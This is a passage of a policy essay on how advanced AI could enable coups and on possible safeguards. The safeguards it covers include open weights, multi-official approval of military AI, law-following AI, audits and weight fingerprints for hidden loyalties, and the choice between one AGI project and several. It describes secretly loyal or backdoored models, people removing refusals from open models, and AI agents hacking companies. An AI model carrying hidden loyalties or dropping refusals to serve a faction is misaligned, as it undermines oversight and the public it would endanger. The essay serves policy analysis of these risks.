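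Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly produce a virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models with a certain level of biological skill would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by a little over 0.1 percentage points a year. COVID killed about 30 million people, so this averages just over 30,000 deaths a year, although most years would have none. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many competent terrorists there are.

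David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has revived the accusation LeCun made in 2023. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks again accused Amodei of seeking regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Compulsory tests could have that effect if they were expensive. Amodei wants to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would help small developers until they built a model capable enough to need testing.

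In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. He argued that fear of runaway AI could itself cause this, because frightened people might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). LeCun had said something similar about Altman. OpenAI is one of the handful, because it keeps its strongest models closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025.

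LeCun had hardly changed his position. In June he gave a speech at the United Nations' open-source week. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), which reports on the speech, argues that closed AI is too expensive and too centrally controlled for most countries to rely on. In October LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that recent incidents of AI agents hacking other companies came from badly designed safeguards and were entirely preventable. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open models by September and decided against it.

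### What free weights can and cannot do

The American government can cut a country off from a closed American model overnight, as it did with Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Nobody can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei lists this as a danger, because a developer who discovers that its open model can help make weapons cannot take it back.

Open weights also help people who would otherwise have no suitable AI. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone. Both uses make people more independent, but neither would threaten a dictator's hold on power.

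To use a powerful model, people need compute as well as weights. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. If a newspaper can afford to run 20 copies of an open model and a government can run two million, the government can read every citizen's messages while the newspaper works through one leaked archive. Stead and Hobbs add that a developer could make its AI available to everyone and still keep almost all the economic benefit.

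Developers can also stop releasing their models openly. Open models trail the best publicly available ones by several months, and by an unknown amount more if companies hold back their strongest systems. A company that builds AI capable of winning wars has strong reasons not to release it, and few governments would let it. Openness therefore offers the least protection when one group is far ahead. It offers more protection when the leader is only slightly ahead, or when a supplier threatens to cut off a customer.

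Access to the weights also makes it easier to look for hidden loyalties, but not as much as one might hope. The best method Lamerton and Roger found was to examine the training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But a Swiss public consortium has shown that a developer can publish everything, including the data and code.

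The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, thinks restrictions on open models could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. A sensible policy would set different access rules for different AI abilities, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would share skill in strategy and general office work as widely as possible, because it is mostly useful and very dangerous if only one person has it. They would give hacking skill first to those who protect critical systems. They would let only a few people use AI that designs weapons, and several branches of government would monitor how those people used it.

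### Rules about who may give orders

Developers already write model specs, which describe how an AI should behave, and train the AI to follow them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want model specs, government contracts and laws to forbid AI from helping with a coup. A law takes longer to adopt than a company's own rule, but it is harder to remove.

Their most important rule is that no one person should command enough military AI to seize the state. An army could put small groups of robots under separate officers, so that a general who wanted to use them all would have to persuade many people. Or it could require several officials to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Suppose each of five officials has an independent 20% chance of backing a coup. If any one of them could give the order, the chance that at least one would back a coup is 67%. If three have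 to agree, the chance that enough of them would is about 6%. But if the president appoints all five for their loyalty, their decisions are not independent, and requiring three to agree gives very little protection.

The rule has to bind the head of government, who may call it an insult to the commander-in-chief. The rule would also slow the army down in a war. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home and an off switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. Whoever holds the switch could disarm the country, so the switch needs as much protection as the weapons.

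A related proposal is that AI should put the law above its operator's instructions. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when these would benefit the people they work for. The law already treats human agents this way, since an employee who commits a crime for his boss is still responsible for it. An AI is harder to punish. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds practical difficulties with sanctions such as disabling it, confiscating its assets or destroying it. The alternative is to design AI that treats the law as binding even when no punishment would follow.

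Requiring AI to obey the law would stop a president from ordering robots to arrest the legislature, but not from persuading the legislature to change the law first. Much of what happens in an executive coup is legal or nearly so. Someone also has to decide what the law means when people disagree. An AI that followed lawmakers' intentions would give them too much power, because they might have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could make themselves rulers. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to be the government, but perfectly obedient robots would not. An AI that interpreted the text for itself might act on a loophole. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have no complete solution, and recommend testing AI on a huge number of strange cases before anyone relies on it.

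Law-following AI also conflicts with open weights. A militia that downloads a model can train it to stop refusing illegal orders, just as thousands of people have already removed other refusals from models.

### Audits and shared access

Audits are meant to catch company leaders who build secret loyalties into AI. Auditors need access to the model's internals, training data and code because questioning the model reveals very little. Companies can also make tampering harder by having different teams control different stages of training. They can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the finished model's weights, and store copies in several places. If anyone later alters the weights, the fingerprint will no longer match.

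These measures must apply to the company's most senior people, because they can usually overrule the security staff. A fingerprint of an AI system cannot reveal a loyalty that was already there when the fingerprint was taken. If auditors had to rely on the company's own AI, it might have the same loyalty as the system they were checking. Some loyalties are also written openly into a contract, such as one requiring a president's robots to obey the president, and no audit is needed to find them.

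Sharing access would prevent one group from having the only superhuman adviser. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want legislators from all the main parties, auditors, many employees and some foreign governments to get the same level of access as company executives and the head of state. If they can't have it, they should at least see records of how others use the system. It would also make sense to include courts and rival firms, since judges have to rule on what the government does and rivals have the expertise to notice something odd. But all these users would depend on whoever runs the computers. The company could give legislators a slower service, or the government could cut off their access on national security grounds. Secrets would also leak more easily with hundreds of users, since a foreign spy would need to compromise only one of them.

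### Suppliers, charters, owners and a halt

A state that buys AI from several companies is less exposed to a secret loyalty in any one product. This protection fails if the makers of its robots all use the same AI, because one developer could then corrupt every robot. Requiring several suppliers also constrains the defence ministry, which may prefer a single system that is cheaper and works better. Having several suppliers protects the state from each of them, but it can also make any one supplier's refusal easier to ignore. Anthropic's refusal of the US Department of War's demands in 2026 had little effect, although more than 300 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their leaders to "stand together" in rejecting the same demands (PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*).

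Charters and trusts work inside a company. An independent board can dismiss a chief executive who is plotting something if it finds out and the staff accept its decision, which OpenAI's staff did not in 2023. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds a useful rule for companies staffed mostly by AI: these systems should not help executives undermine the board's oversight. But the people who write a charter can often amend it, and a charter does not bind the government.

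Spreading ownership of AI companies would spread income more than control. A citizen with one share gets a dividend, but Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say in how it is run, and small shareholders elsewhere rarely have much more. Public ownership can give a country a model that no foreign company can withdraw, as in Switzerland. It could also give the head of government control of the model, unless an independent body ran it.

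The most drastic proposal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, at least until developers know how to make it safe. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison reports had 1,324 signatures. According to *Anthropic's position on open weights models (2026)*, they asked the American government to help deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei also signed. Hinton said in 2024 that slowing down was no longer feasible because there was too much money to be made.

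Halting AI development before superintelligence would remove the most extreme scenarios, in which one group has an adviser or an army that nobody can match. But the halt would have to bind every capable company and state, including China, and an exception for one government laboratory would create the monopoly that people fear. It might also come too late, because a dictator does not need superintelligence to replace informers and riot police. A ban that covered those uses would have to stop AI at a much lower level of capability.

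### One project or several

Some people want the United States, perhaps with its allies, to merge its leading AI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the idea. Companies that fear being overtaken may skimp on safety, and a single project would have no Western rivals to fear. It could also pool the merged projects' compute and might get better protection from spies.

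The benefits of merging American AI companies into a single project are each uncertain. Regulation might slow a race between companies without merging them, and competition gives companies a reason to expose faults in one another's products. A bigger American lead could leave more time for safety work, but China might respond to the merger by combining its own laboratories and trying harder to steal the model. The single project would be a more valuable target and, if it grew large enough, could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

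The clearest drawback of centralising AI development in a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and few outsiders would know enough to find a secret loyalty built into them. It would also work more closely with the president. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but the project's leaders could end that arrangement whenever they liked, whereas separate companies have to sell their products to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

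More projects mean more leaders who might try to seize power, so having several is not automatically safer. The table assumes that each project's leaders have a 5% chance of trying, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that somebody seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 80% | 4% |
| Five projects that usually stop one another | 10% | 2.5% |
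| Five projects that often fail to stop one another | 40% | 9.6% |

Five projects are safer than one here only if an attempt has less than about a 16% chance of success. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to open weights. Spreading AI widely works when other people who have it can stop someone who misuses it. They might well expose a propaganda campaign in time, but they might not be able to stop an engineered virus.

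An international project could divide control among governments. On a Forethought podcast, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss several designs, including one based on Intelsat, the international organisation founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. That design would treat advanced AI as commercial infrastructure. Member countries would share votes under American leadership and could object if one government tried to take over, but their votes would matter little if the data centres and the soldiers guarding them were all in that government's territory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could gain such a lead that it decides what happens next. The project might publish its models or hand them to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice".

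*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single dominant project, concedes that safety standards are harder to agree on when there are many developers. Shared rules and inspections for several projects would reduce this problem without giving one project all the best AI, but inspectors would need the power to shut a project down.

### A president allied with the leading company

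In one of the two routes that nonplus estimates are most likely, the president of a democracy and the head of the leading AI company make a deal. The company gives the president's staff private use of a model far better than any on sale, and the president gives the company the contract for the army's robots, which are to obey the commander-in-chief.

Many of the remedies would fail because one of the two partners controls them. The president can exclude rival suppliers as security risks. The company can rewrite its model spec and stop serving the legislature. Auditors who report to the president would find nothing the president didn't already know, and public shareholders could probably do nothing. The company's trustees might remove its chief executive if they learned of the deal in time, but they would be defying a president who could ruin the company. A halt agreed years earlier might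 have prevented the company from building the private model, but the president would be one of the people enforcing it.

Open models would help somewhat, because neither partner could withdraw copies that legislators, judges and reporters had already downloaded. A year-old model might be good enough to find the dangerous clause in a robot contract, but it probably could not match a much better model in a long political struggle.

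The best protection would be a law, passed before the army bought the robots, that required several officers to approve any large operation and gave the legislature a say in choosing those officers. The legislature's own auditors would have to inspect the robots' software. Because the company could send an update that removed the approval requirement, the auditors would need to test every update before it took effect and keep checking each robot's software fingerprint afterwards. The president would then need the help of people he had not chosen. If his party controlled the legislature, it could repeal the law, so a constitutional rule that needed opposition votes to repeal would be safer.

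Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards they propose. They answer that even powerful people have good reason to support strong protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. A president who signed these protections into law would also bind the next president, who might come from the other party. That is a good reason to sign while elections are uncertain, but a president who already had an obedient army would lack that reason because they would not have to worry about losing an election.
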